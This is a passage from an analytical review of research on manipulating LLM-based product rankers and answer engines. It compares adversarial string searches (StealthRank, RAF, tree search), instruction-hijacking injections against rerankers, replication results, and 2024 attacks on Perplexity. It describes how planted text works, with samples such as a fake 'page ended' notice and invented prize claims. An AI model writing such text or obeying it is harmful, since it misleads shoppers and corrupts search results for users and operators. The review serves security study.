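The tests used two datasets and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One dataset, STSData, comes from Kumar and Lakkaraju and has ten books, ten cameras and ten coffee machines. The other, Ragroll, has lists of eight products drawn from retail pages. The table gives the STSData results, with the target product at a random place in the prompt. "Tree search" is a black-box method in which one language model writes promotional text and revises it based on the ranker's output.

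| Ranker | Greedy coordinate gradient: average place (text perplexity) | StealthRank | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 (2,449) | 1.5 (76) | 4.0 (35) |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 (21,956) | 1.5 (110) | 4.3 (20) |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 (142,747) | 2.5 (51) | 2.4 (14) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.5 (16,713) | 2.1 (58) | 2.1 (20) |

On Ragroll, StealthRank's average place was between 1.9 and 2.4. Its strings also contained fewer promotional terms than the tree search's. On STSData, 10% to 43% of StealthRank's strings contained at least one such term, compared with 60% to 73% of the tree search's.

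The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Tang and colleagues had it test 20 candidate strings per round, while *Talking Nonsense* tested 256. Their study of human readers was also an easy test, because it compared StealthRank's strings only with strings from greedy coordinate gradient search. Over 183 comparisons, people found StealthRank's strings more fluent, more persuasive and less manipulative. StealthRank's text perplexity of 76 is far below the older method's 2,449, but the examples in the paper are broken English that a careful shopper would find odd.

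StealthRank's strings were also sensitive to small changes. Tang and colleagues compared strings from successive rounds of one search and found pairs that differed by a single token, in which one string put the product first and the other left it out of the answer. A seller can't check a string for this problem without running the target model.

### What fluency costs

Requiring a string to be readable doesn't always worsen its rank, even though each extra requirement rules out some strings that would have worked. In a test on coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues dropped or reweighted parts of the energy. The version that put most weight on fluency and ignored promotional terms had the lowest text perplexity, 59, and the best average rank, 1.1, but 88% of its successful strings contained a promotional term. The full method had an average rank of 1.2 and a text perplexity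 of 72, with promotional terms in 6% of its successful strings. In this test, avoiding promotional terms made the search harder, rather than keeping the text fluent.

The pattern makes sense because "top choice" is ordinary English and also close to a request for first place. But the test used one product category and one model, and the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 is well within the spread of the trials.

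*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026) found an even clearer benefit from readability. Its method, Rank Anything First (RAF), optimizes text for both rank and readability. On Llama-3.1-8B, with all three STSData categories, RAF brought products to an average place of 3.7 with a text perplexity of 14. Without the readability objective, the average place was 5.0 and the perplexity 75. The search for rank alone struggled to settle because its shortlist of tokens changed greatly between steps, and it took several times longer, although in principle it should find strings at least as strong. The readability objective made progress steadier by keeping the search among plausible continuations. With readability as the only objective, products averaged 5.8, so adding fluent text to a description doesn't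 by itself raise the product's rank.

### RAF: choosing each token in two stages

RAF writes its string from left to right, one token at a time. In the first stage, it shortlists 512 candidate tokens by combining the gradient of the ranking loss with the language model's estimate of which tokens would read naturally at that point. In the second stage, it computes the exact ranking and readability losses for each candidate and draws one at random, strongly favoring those with a low weighted sum of the two. It repeats both stages until the choice stabilizes, then moves to the next token.

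The weight on readability depends on the position:

$$w_{\text{read}} = \beta\,\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and reaches $H_{\max}$ when every token is equally likely. Xing and colleagues set β to 2. After "stainless", for example, a model gives "steel" nearly all the probability, so the weight is close to 2 and the search will rarely pick another word, which would stand out. At the start of a sentence, many words are plausible, so the weight is lower and the ranking loss, whose weight stays at 40, has more influence on the choice.

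This design causes one of the two common failures that Xing and colleagues describe. If the model is confident about how a description should continue, RAF writes a smooth continuation that doesn't change the ranking. In the other failure, strings for different products end up with the same stock phrases, such as praise for a user-friendly interface, and a shop could spot the repetition by comparing its listings.

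Xing and colleagues tested RAF on the same four open models, with ten random product orders per product. With nothing planted, the average place in a list of ten should be about 5.5. RAF's averages ranged from 2.4 to 5.3 across models and categories and were better than StealthRank's in every case. RAF's text perplexity was between 11 and 29, against 40 to 96 for StealthRank. The perplexity figures cover the description and the string together, so the older gibberish strings scored at most 240 here rather than in the thousands.

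The content of the strings explains some of RAF's success. One example is a claim that an invented novel won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, and another is a claim that many users praise a coffee machine's ease of use. When the search has to produce readable English, it finds the kind of text a dishonest copywriter would write, so there is little difference between an optimized string and persuasive rewriting.

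### Transfer to models outside the search

Most sellers can't get the weights of the model that ranks their pages, so they would have to optimize a string on a substitute model and rely on it transferring. Kumar and Lakkaraju noted that strings found by greedy coordinate gradient search had transferred to GPT-4, but those strings were meant to bypass safety training. Manipulating a ranking is harder, because the string has to lift one particular name above its rivals in a prompt that changes with every query. Tang and colleagues did not test transfer.

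Xing and colleagues used strings for cameras that they had optimized on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average rank on each model. For comparison, it includes RAF strings optimized directly on the model being tested.

| Ranker | RAF, optimized on Llama | RAF, optimized on this ranker | StealthRank, optimized on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 |
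| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | not possible | 5.95 |

RAF transferred well among the small open models. On Vicuna, strings optimized on Llama worked better than strings optimized on Vicuna itself. This is easier to explain if several models respond to the same flattering claims than if RAF exploits quirks of one model's weights.

On GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, the effect disappeared. Xing and colleagues say that RAF keeps "partial effectiveness" on closed models, but they don't claim it reliably compromises them. Even "partial effectiveness" seems too strong, because the average place of 5.76 is slightly worse than the 5.5 they give for a product with no planted text. They calculated that baseline and don't report how GPT-5.1 ranked the cameras without planted text. If GPT-5.1 tended to place these cameras low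 or leave them out, RAF may have helped a little, but that can't be determined from their data.

### The same strings under one unfamiliar prompt

The two papers also report different results for StealthRank. For coffee machines on Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues reported an average rank of 1.8, and Xing and colleagues 7.3. Xing and colleagues say that earlier evaluations always put the target last in the list, which may have favoured it. But Tang and colleagues wrote that they did this only during the search and used random positions in testing.

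A larger comparison in *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. It tested all three string methods, tree search and ten styles of rewriting on 729 products and other items from five datasets. The ranking prompt was the same for every method, and the string methods had not used it in their searches. For each item, the researchers took the median place over ten shuffled orders. They reported the places gained as a fraction of the most that any item could gain, so in a list of ten, a score of 0.1 means a rise of 0.9 places.

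| Method | Score on Llama-3.1-8B | Share of items newly moved to first place | Text perplexity, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 0.013 | 0% | 9.0 times |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 1.6 times |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 4.3 times |
| One model-written sales pitch, no feedback | 0.053 | 7% | 0.7 times |
| Best rewriting style | 0.125 | 22% | 0.4 times |
| Tree search | 0.179 | 24% | 0.8 times |

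The researchers had optimized the strings on Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the attacker had the right weights and lacked only the prompt. Even so, the strings raised an item by less than a third of a place in a list of ten. Greedy coordinate gradient search produced valid strings for only 30 items, so its results are the least certain.

Nimase and colleagues also used two evaluation scripts to score the strings that StealthRank's own code had produced. The average score was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with the shared one. On STSData, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The scripts differed in how they listed the products, how they worded the query and whether they took a median over several product orders. StealthRank's script also wrapped the prompt for Llama-3.1 in the formatting markers of the older Llama-2. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so any of them could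 be responsible. A search that varies only the product order does not select for strings that work when other parts of the prompt change.

This retest is more damaging because it does not come from a rival group. Xiyang Hu is an author of the StealthRank paper, the RAF paper and *GEO-Bench*.

One fair objection to the table is that it counts every dataset equally. RAF scored 0.18 on Ragroll, which supplies 399 of the 729 items, but lost ground on two of the other datasets. If every item counts equally, RAF's score rises to 0.097 and it overtakes the sales pitch, though not the tree search or the best rewriting style. Another fair objection is that some methods may change more text than others. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a short added string with a rewrite of the whole page confuses a better search with greater freedom to edit. This applies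 to the rewriting styles, which replace the full description. It applies less to the tree search, which also adds text at the end, though each of its additions can be up to 200 tokens long, compared with 30 for StealthRank.

### Who could use these strings

Computing power is not an obstacle to these attacks. Nimase and colleagues used about 430 hours of GPU time on StealthRank and 400 on RAF, or roughly half an hour per item. A seller with one product could afford that, and so could a marketing agency with a thousand clients.

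The seller needs the weights of the ranking model and, it seems, its prompt. A seller can get both when the operator runs a downloadable model with a published ranking prompt. No experiment covered here measures the strings in that situation on a realistic range of products, and Nimase and colleagues describe such an experiment as the direct test of their result. They also suggest that the strings might work better if the search covered many prompts at once, much as Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings worked better when the search covered many product orders.

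The evidence that these strings work against a closed engine is weak. Besides the GPT-5.1 result, Nimase and colleagues tried the strings on GPT-4o-mini, where StealthRank scored 0.034, RAF 0.013 and greedy coordinate gradient search slightly below zero. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest model to manipulate with any method, but the tree search still scored 0.096. Yin and colleagues optimized all three kinds of string on the same model that served as reranker and generator, but the strings still got the product into the final answer in only about 2% of trials or fewer once the page had to pass through a full pipeline.

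Of these strings, only RAF's fluent claims transferred, on small open models. Writing such claims also depends least on access to the weights, since the Dune's seller can make up a prize for the product without computing a gradient.

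## Injected instructions in side-by-side comparisons

Writing an injected instruction doesn't require gradients either. Qian, Zeng and colleagues tested two such instructions on rerankers that take several documents in one prompt. Their paper, *The Ranking Blind Spot*, appeared at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025.

### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Both texts begin with a marker, an invented tag that appears nowhere else in the prompt, followed by a closing quotation mark. The pairwise template puts each passage between quotation marks, so the extra one makes the passage seem to end early. The lines after it address the model directly and seem to come from the shop.

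Qian and colleagues call the first attack Decision Objective Hijacking. The planted lines replace the model's task with an instruction to ignore relevance and give the label of the passage that contains the marker. If the Tarn is passage A and the Dune, which contains the marker, is passage B, the model only has to find the marker and answer B, without comparing a waterproof boot with a sandal.

Decision Criteria Hijacking changes what counts as relevant but not the task, so the model still answers the shop's question in the shop's format. The planted text instructs the model to treat the passage with the marker as the most relevant one, whatever it is about.

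To replace the ranking task, an attacker must know that the ranker compares pairs, because the planted text has to request an answer the ranker's software will accept, such as one of two letters. Qian and colleagues call this a grey-box attack and describe it as a proof of concept with limited use. An attacker who redefines relevance can use the same text for pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, because the operator's own prompt still sets the answer format. They call this attack fully black-box, which is nearly right, though the text's closing quotation mark relies on a template that puts passages in quotation marks.

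### 4,096 trials per setting

Qian and colleagues used the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning queries. For pairwise ranking, they paired a passage that human assessors gave the top grade with one the assessors graded lower. For listwise ranking, they built lists of four passages with different grades. Each combination of model, scheme, attack and year had up to 4,096 trials.

In each trial the model first ranked the clean passages. The researchers then planted the text in a passage that had lost and ran the model again. An attack succeeded if the model preferred that passage to its rival, picked it from the set or ranked it first in the list. Because the passage had lost the first time, an edit with no effect would rarely count as a success.

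The table shows the success rates on the 2019 queries, with the text at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise: replace task | Pairwise: redefine relevance | Setwise: replace task | Setwise: redefine relevance | Listwise: replace task | Listwise: redefine relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 27% | 72% | 62% | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 95% | 92% | 97% | 52% | 98% |
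| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 45% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 71% | 98% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 59% | 100% |

Redefining relevance succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, the only closed model, in all 4,096 pairwise trials. Results on the 2020 queries were nearly the same. Replacing the task worked best in pairwise ranking, where a single letter determines the result. In listwise ranking, redefining relevance usually worked better, by a wide margin on most of the larger models.

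Qian and colleagues say injected instructions work because the model can't reliably tell where a document ends and its instructions begin, and because it doesn't keep following the first instruction when a second conflicts with it.

### The Queensland repeat

Yin and colleagues, the Queensland group, reran these experiments in February 2026 with the original code and eight of the same models, in a paper accepted at SIGIR 2026, the main conference on search. On the 2019 queries, the new rates differed from the originals by about 2 percentage points on average in pairwise ranking and by 3 to 6 in setwise ranking. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini was again between 98% and 100% in both.

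The results for listwise ranking matched less well. The original listwise prompt for replacing the task contained an error that made models return unusable output. Yin and colleagues corrected it after consulting Qian and colleagues, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 59% to 40% while Gemma-3-12B's rose from 45% to 55%. Because the corrected text differs from the text used in the other two schemes, Yin and colleagues left this setting out of most later comparisons.

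The prompt error probably wasn't the only fault in the original run. Gemma-3-27B also returned just 293 usable lists when the planted text redefined relevance, an attack the error didn't affect. The repeat produced 4,077. The number format may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues ran every model in bfloat16 because Gemma-3 doesn't support float16, but Qian and colleagues didn't report which format they used.

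Small models varied most between the two runs. Qwen3-8B's pairwise rate for redefined relevance fell from 27% to 8%, and its setwise rate rose from 62% to 84%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to software differences they couldn't fully trace. With shifts this large, a trend that depends on small models needs more support than one run.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

To measure the harm to searchers, Yin and colleagues retrieved passages with BM25 and had a model rerank the top 100 using the setwise method. They planted the text in every candidate that assessors had graded 0 and left the relevant ones unchanged. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries for six of the fifteen models.

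| Reranker | No attack | Replace task, text at end | Replace task, text at start | Redefine relevance, text at end | Redefine relevance, text at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
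| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

BM25 alone scores 0.51, so the shop would do better without its reranker after almost every attack in the table. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, is the exception. The average score of the twelve decoder-only models that could rank competently falls from 0.69 to 0.23. Qian and colleagues had reported similar collapses, such as a fall from 0.74 to 0.07 for Llama-3-70B.

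These numbers assume that every irrelevant passage carries the planted text and no relevant passage does, so a model that follows the instruction almost reverses the ranking. The fall to 0.07 shows how reliably Llama-3.3-70B follows planted text, but it is a poor guide to the damage one seller could do. If one irrelevant page takes first place above ten equally relevant pages, nDCG@10 falls only from 1 to 0.78.

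Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which candidates are irrelevant and can edit all of them, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also added the planted text after BM25 had retrieved the candidates, so it could not affect retrieval. When they later made attacked pages pass through retrieval again, they used Qwen3-8B as the reranker because they had found it both effective and vulnerable in this study.

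### Where the text sits and how long the page is

Qian and colleagues moved the redefinition to the start of the passage, partly because a search system might cut off the end of a long document. Three of the four models they tested were about as vulnerable as before, and they concluded that placement doesn't matter. However, the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 95% to 59% in pairwise ranking, and the same drop appeared in the repeat.

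Setwise ranking is more sensitive than pairwise ranking to where the injected text appears. When that text redefined relevance, placing it at the end was more effective than placing it at the start, by roughly 20 points at most sizes of Qwen3. When it replaced the task, Gemma-3 showed a gap of 10 to 20 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that position matters less in pairwise ranking because the prompt contains so little other text that an instruction stands out wherever it is.

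The effect on nDCG@10 was even clearer. Planted text lowered the score more at the end than at the start on 14 of the 15 models, by 0.11 on average. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 when the task-replacing text came first and only 0.16 when it came last. With monoT5, by contrast, relevance words worked best at the start. A seller with a long page would therefore have to choose between the end, where the text is more effective, and the start, where it survives truncation. The Dune's description is short, so its seller would not face this choice.

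Yin and colleagues also ran the attacks on four specialised collections: TREC-COVID (biomedical research), Touché-2020 (arguments), SciFact (scientific claims) and DBpedia (descriptions of people, places and things). Across models, the attacks' success rate on the general web queries correlated at 0.97 with their average rate on these collections. The rates were slightly lower on the specialised collections overall.

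DBpedia was the most vulnerable of the four collections and has the shortest documents, averaging 50 words. Attacks succeeded less often on Touché-2020, whose documents average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, whose documents average 161. Yin and colleagues suspect dilution, since a fixed instruction makes up less of a longer document. SciFact is an exception, because it resisted better than Touché-2020 despite having shorter documents. They attribute this to its two-level relevance grades, which change how the test builds its candidate sets. Because the collections also differ in topic and grading, isolating the effect of length would require varying the length of the same documents.

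High success rates also don't necessarily make search results much worse. The attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia than on the 2019 web queries, but nDCG@10 fell less there.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable, and earlier papers had reported similar results. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found a correlation of 0.63 between model size and injection success across ten models, perhaps because larger models follow instructions better. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that models people rated more highly were also easier to attack on text tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test of AI agents, found the same pattern, partly because weak models often try to carry out the attacker's task and fail.

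Yin and colleagues tested the claim within two families of open models, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows the models' rates on the 2019 queries, with the injected text at the end of the document.

| Model | Pairwise: replace task | Pairwise: redefine relevance | Setwise: replace task | Setwise: redefine relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 16% | 4% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% |
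| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75% | 76% | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3% | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% |

Gemma-3 fits the claim well, apart from a dip at 27B. But the 1B model's low attack success rates don't show that it resists injection, because a model that struggles to follow the ranking prompt can't be expected to follow injected instructions. It often failed to produce valid output, and its nDCG@10 without any attack was 0.23, less than half of BM25's.

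Qwen3 models become more vulnerable with size only in setwise ranking. In pairwise ranking, instructions that replaced the ranking task succeeded against the smallest model in 99.9% of trials, more often than against any larger one. Instructions that redefined relevance succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest model, 3% and 8% against the next two sizes, and almost always against the two largest. Yin and colleagues still consider size a primary factor in vulnerability, with exceptions that depend on the model family and the attack.

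The difference between the attacks may explain some of this. A 0.6-billion-parameter model can find a tag and report its label. Redefining relevance requires the model to keep doing the shop's task while applying a new standard, which may take more ability. That would explain the rise with model size in setwise ranking, but not the jump back up to 75% at 0.6B.

Qian and colleagues' test on real web pages also contradicts their main claim. They took ten queries, mostly on trending topics, collected Google's top ten pages for each, and added the redefinition to the end of the page that Llama-3 had ranked last. They then repeated the ranking with eleven wordings of the pairwise prompt. Depending on the wording, the page rose an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places on Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 places on Llama-3-70B, and the larger model resisted better under every wording.

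A page that won every comparison would climb nine places, from last to first, so even the 8B result is far from the near-certain success of the main tests. Raw web pages are much longer than the 56-word passages in the main test, which fits the dilution explanation, but ten queries are too few to settle whether it is correct.

Work on other kinds of injection has since moved against a simple size rule:

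- In a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. Success rates ran from 0.5% to 8.5%.
- *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tried injections found on real web pages. They worked in 4.2% of runs on small models and 1.2% on large ones.
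- *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen-2.5. Success rose to 47% at 7 billion parameters and then slipped to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which did the ordinary task equally well, gave in 27% of the time.
- In *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of 19 models, the rates were 26% for GPT-5, 13% for its successor GPT-5.4 and 8% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

None of these studies tested rankings, and most involved agents with tools. Together with the Qwen3 results, they support the narrower claim that a model must be capable enough to follow planted text before the text can work, and that beyond that point its training determines whether it does. Gemma-3 reaches that point somewhere between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so its results look like a general rule that larger models are more vulnerable.

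### Why Flan-T5 resists

All the Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama models are decoder-only. They process a prompt from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In an encoder-decoder model such as Flan-T5, an encoder processes the whole input in both directions, and a decoder then generates the answer.

Yin and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded against the two Flan-T5 models, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, only 3.2% and 3.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B. The Flan-T5 averages leave out listwise ranking, where the models never returned a valid list, even for clean passages, while the Qwen3 average includes it. Over pairwise and setwise ranking alone, the gap is wider.

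| Model | Average success, pairwise and setwise only |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% |

Gemma-3-1B resists injected instructions nearly as well as Flan-T5, but only because it ranks passages so badly. Flan-T5-XL matches Llama-3.1-8B's nDCG@10 of 0.69 on clean passages, so its resistance doesn't come from a failure to understand the task.

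Flan-T5-Large ranked slightly better under attack: its score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 when the planted text came first. The test design can explain this, because only irrelevant passages carried the text. A model that treats it as off-topic would rank those passages lower, which improves the ranking.

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the encoder processes the whole prompt at once, which reduces the influence of whatever comes last. The second is that T5's original training, in which the model fills in missing stretches of text, may train it to detect words that don't belong.

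The first explanation covers only part of the evidence. Injected text that replaced the task also succeeded against Qwen3-0.6B in 99.8% of pairwise trials when it came at the start of a passage, which a preference for recent text can't explain. In the same test, the attack on Flan-T5-Large itself succeeded more often when the text came last (4.3%) than when it came first (0.9%). Nobody has tested the second explanation directly.

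In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for where inside decoder-only models an injected instruction changes the model's choice of source. They gave each model a query and four web sources, added an instruction to the end of one source telling the model to favour it, and asked for the best source. When the instruction changed the answer, they reran the model, replacing the output of one internal component at a time with its output from the run without the instruction.

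A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for most of the change. These heads copy whichever option label they attend to, and the planted text redirects their attention to another label. The pattern held in Llama-3, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Running the same experiment on Flan-T5 might show whether the encoder blocks that redirection.

Training is the main alternative to the architectural explanations. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and its developers tuned it on a large set of academic tasks, many with short answers. A model that can't write a ranked list on request may be less responsive to unfamiliar instructions in general, including injected ones. Flan-T5 was also the only encoder-decoder family in the experiment, so the effects of architecture and training can't be separated. Testing a decoder-only model trained on the same tasks would help separate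 them.

Flan-T5's resistance may not extend to other kinds of planted text, since relevance words raised passages on monoT5, which has the same basic design.

### Models released in 2026

GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 all date from 2025, and none of these studies repeated the 4,096-trial design on a newer model. The closest test is a product recommendation experiment from June 2026. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. Paeng planted an instruction in one of the four documents about the target product, the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, and counted how often that product came first or second. Each figure below comes from 50 or 100 runs.

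| Model | No planted text | Instruction | Instruction in a page about three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | not reported | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | not reported | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | not reported | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 14% |

The instruction helped the product on every GPT model and hurt it on the two larger Claude models. GPT-5.4's rise to 82% came with both the instruction and a longer page, and the extra length might help by itself. When Paeng tripled the page's length with genuine reviews instead, Opus went from 54% to 66% and Sonnet from 26% to 40%, though neither change was statistically significant.

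The Claude results are also evidence against the size rule. In Paeng's tests, planted text could still help the product only with Haiku, the smallest of the three models, and Opus penalized the product most. Paeng notes that the models may differ in training as well as size, so the experiment can't show which is responsible.

On Opus, the altered page weakened the effect of the seller's other pages and was worse than having no fourth page. Three of the four Edifier documents contained no planted text. When Paeng replaced the fourth with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the earbuds in 28% of runs. With the instruction in place, Opus recommended them in 8% of runs, and with the instruction, a longer page and several kinds of sales talk together, it never recommended them.

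Opus never refused to answer, but it listed other products. In a variant that required a verdict on each document, it flagged the instruction in every run and wrote in 96% of runs that it would judge the products on merit. It recommended the Edifier in 4%. Telling Opus to go by battery life, noise cancelling and other specifications helped more than warning it about manipulation, but the Edifier's recommendation rate recovered only to 36%.

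Paeng points out that a competitor could exploit this by planting an instruction in a page about a rival's product. In the shoe shop, the Dune's seller might post a review of the Tarn with a crude instruction to recommend it, and a reranker that behaved like Opus would rank the Tarn lower. Paeng presents this only as a technical possibility, because the experiment gave all 40 documents directly to the model.

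The evidence for it is also weak outside one brand. With the instruction, longer page and sales talk combined, Opus's recommendations fell by 34 points for Apple's earbuds and by 14 for Samsung's, and the Samsung drop was small enough to be chance.

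## Attacks on Perplexity and Bing Copilot in 2024, and competition among attackers

The experiments with injected instructions described so far used prompts that the researchers wrote. In 2024, two university teams tested planted text on commercial products. A team at Berkeley attacked a model from Perplexity, and one at ETH Zurich attacked both Perplexity and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's answer engine. Both teams pointed the products to the attacked pages in nearly all their tests, so their results provide little evidence of how often the products would find an ordinary seller's page on their own.

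### Brand, page and position before any attack

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, began by measuring what makes a model recommend one product over another when nobody has tampered with the pages. They collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers' websites, in 50 categories from shampoo to lawn mowers. The experiments used one page from each of eight brands per category, cut to 1,000 characters. They gave the model all eight pages in random order, each under its product's name, and asked for a paragraph on every product, best first. A product scored 8 points for first place, 7 for second and so on, and 0 if the model left it out.

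A model might put a Samsung tablet first because of the name, the text of the page or the page's place in the prompt. To separate these factors, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite every page for each of the eight products, so that, for example, Samsung's sales text also described a tablet from CHUWI, a much less famous brand. They then randomly combined names, pages and positions 80 times per category. For each factor they calculated an F-statistic, which divides the variation in scores between groups (say, between brand names) by the variation within them. A value of 1 means that the factor makes no difference.

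The effects of brand name, page text and position in the prompt varied by model. Brand names had a strong effect on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, while page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo. Position had the largest effect on Mixtral 8x22, with a median F-statistic of about 127. All the models favoured pages near the start of the prompt, although the prompt told them to put the best products first. Even on GPT-4 Turbo, a bad page could lower a well-known brand's ranking. The Samsung tablet ranked high with any page except CHUWI's.

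### A tree of candidate texts

The maker of an obscure tablet could therefore expect little from honest improvements to its page on GPT-4 Turbo. Planted text did much better. Pfrommer and colleagues found theirs with a tree search, adapted from a 2023 method for getting past chatbots' safety training. An attacking model writes the text, and the recommender's answers decide which drafts survive:

1. The attacking model reads the product's page and writes three starting texts.
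2. It writes three revisions of each text. Before each revision it reviews the earlier attempts, the recommender's answers to them and the scores they earned.
3. A program puts each revision at the top of the product's page, runs the recommender twice with the pages in random order and averages the product's two scores.
4. If a text averages more than 7 points out of 8, the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the five best texts, discards the rest and returns to step 2, for up to five rounds.

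These limits allow about 70 texts and 140 test answers per product. The original method needed another model to judge whether a jailbreak had worked, but here the score is the product's place in the list. The attacking model has no access to the rivals' pages.

The winning texts mixed injected instructions with sales talk. One, for a beard trimmer, included a message to the recommender that user satisfaction depended on listing this trimmer first, followed by praise for its blades and criticism of competing products. Another contained a false notice that the web page had ended and a claim that any page that didn't feature the product was out of date.

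In each category the search promoted the product that had ranked lowest. The last row of the table is the Perplexity test described below.

| Recommender | Average places gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo's result is the surprising one, because ordinary page text had barely affected its rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it sensitive to anything that looks like a user's instruction, wherever it appears in the prompt.

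### Carrying the text over to Perplexity

Perplexity offered no programmatic access to its full search tool, so the team used Sonar Large Online, its model with web access. They put altered copies of the product pages on their own server, under random file names so that the addresses revealed nothing about the pages. Then they gave the model the eight addresses and told it to base its answer only on those pages. They planted the text that the attack search had found against GPT-4 Turbo, repeating it 15 times throughout each page in case Perplexity's software read only fragments.

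The promoted products rose by 2.89 places on average. In this frozen-context test of a commercial model, Sonar received the pages' addresses, so it didn't have to find them, and they didn't compete with the rest of the web. Martinez warns that a model given addresses, a model with a search tool and the product consumers see are different systems, even when they share a brand name. A reader or a filter would easily notice fifteen copies of a sales pitch, although a site owner can hide text from readers.

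On the other hand, these texts achieved over half of the possible gain on Perplexity even though nobody had tuned them to it. RAF's strings did not do as well on GPT-5.1, though that is a much newer model. The search was also kept shallow to save money, and a company with one product to promote could afford a deeper one.

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the consumer version of Perplexity by hand in May 2024, using three blender pages. Without planted text, the tool tended not to pick one of the three and drew on other sources. With planted text, it consistently recommended the target, a Smeg blender, and two answers repeated a sentence from the planted text word for word. They call this evidence anecdotal.

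They assumed that a search engine would still retrieve an altered page, because its embedding had a median similarity of 0.93 to that of the original, against 0.47 for two arbitrary pages. Arbitrary pages are too weak a baseline, since a page competes with others about the same kind of product, whose embeddings are already close together. A small shift can be enough to drop it from the results, and only end-to-end tests can measure how often that happens.

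### An invented camera on Bing Copilot

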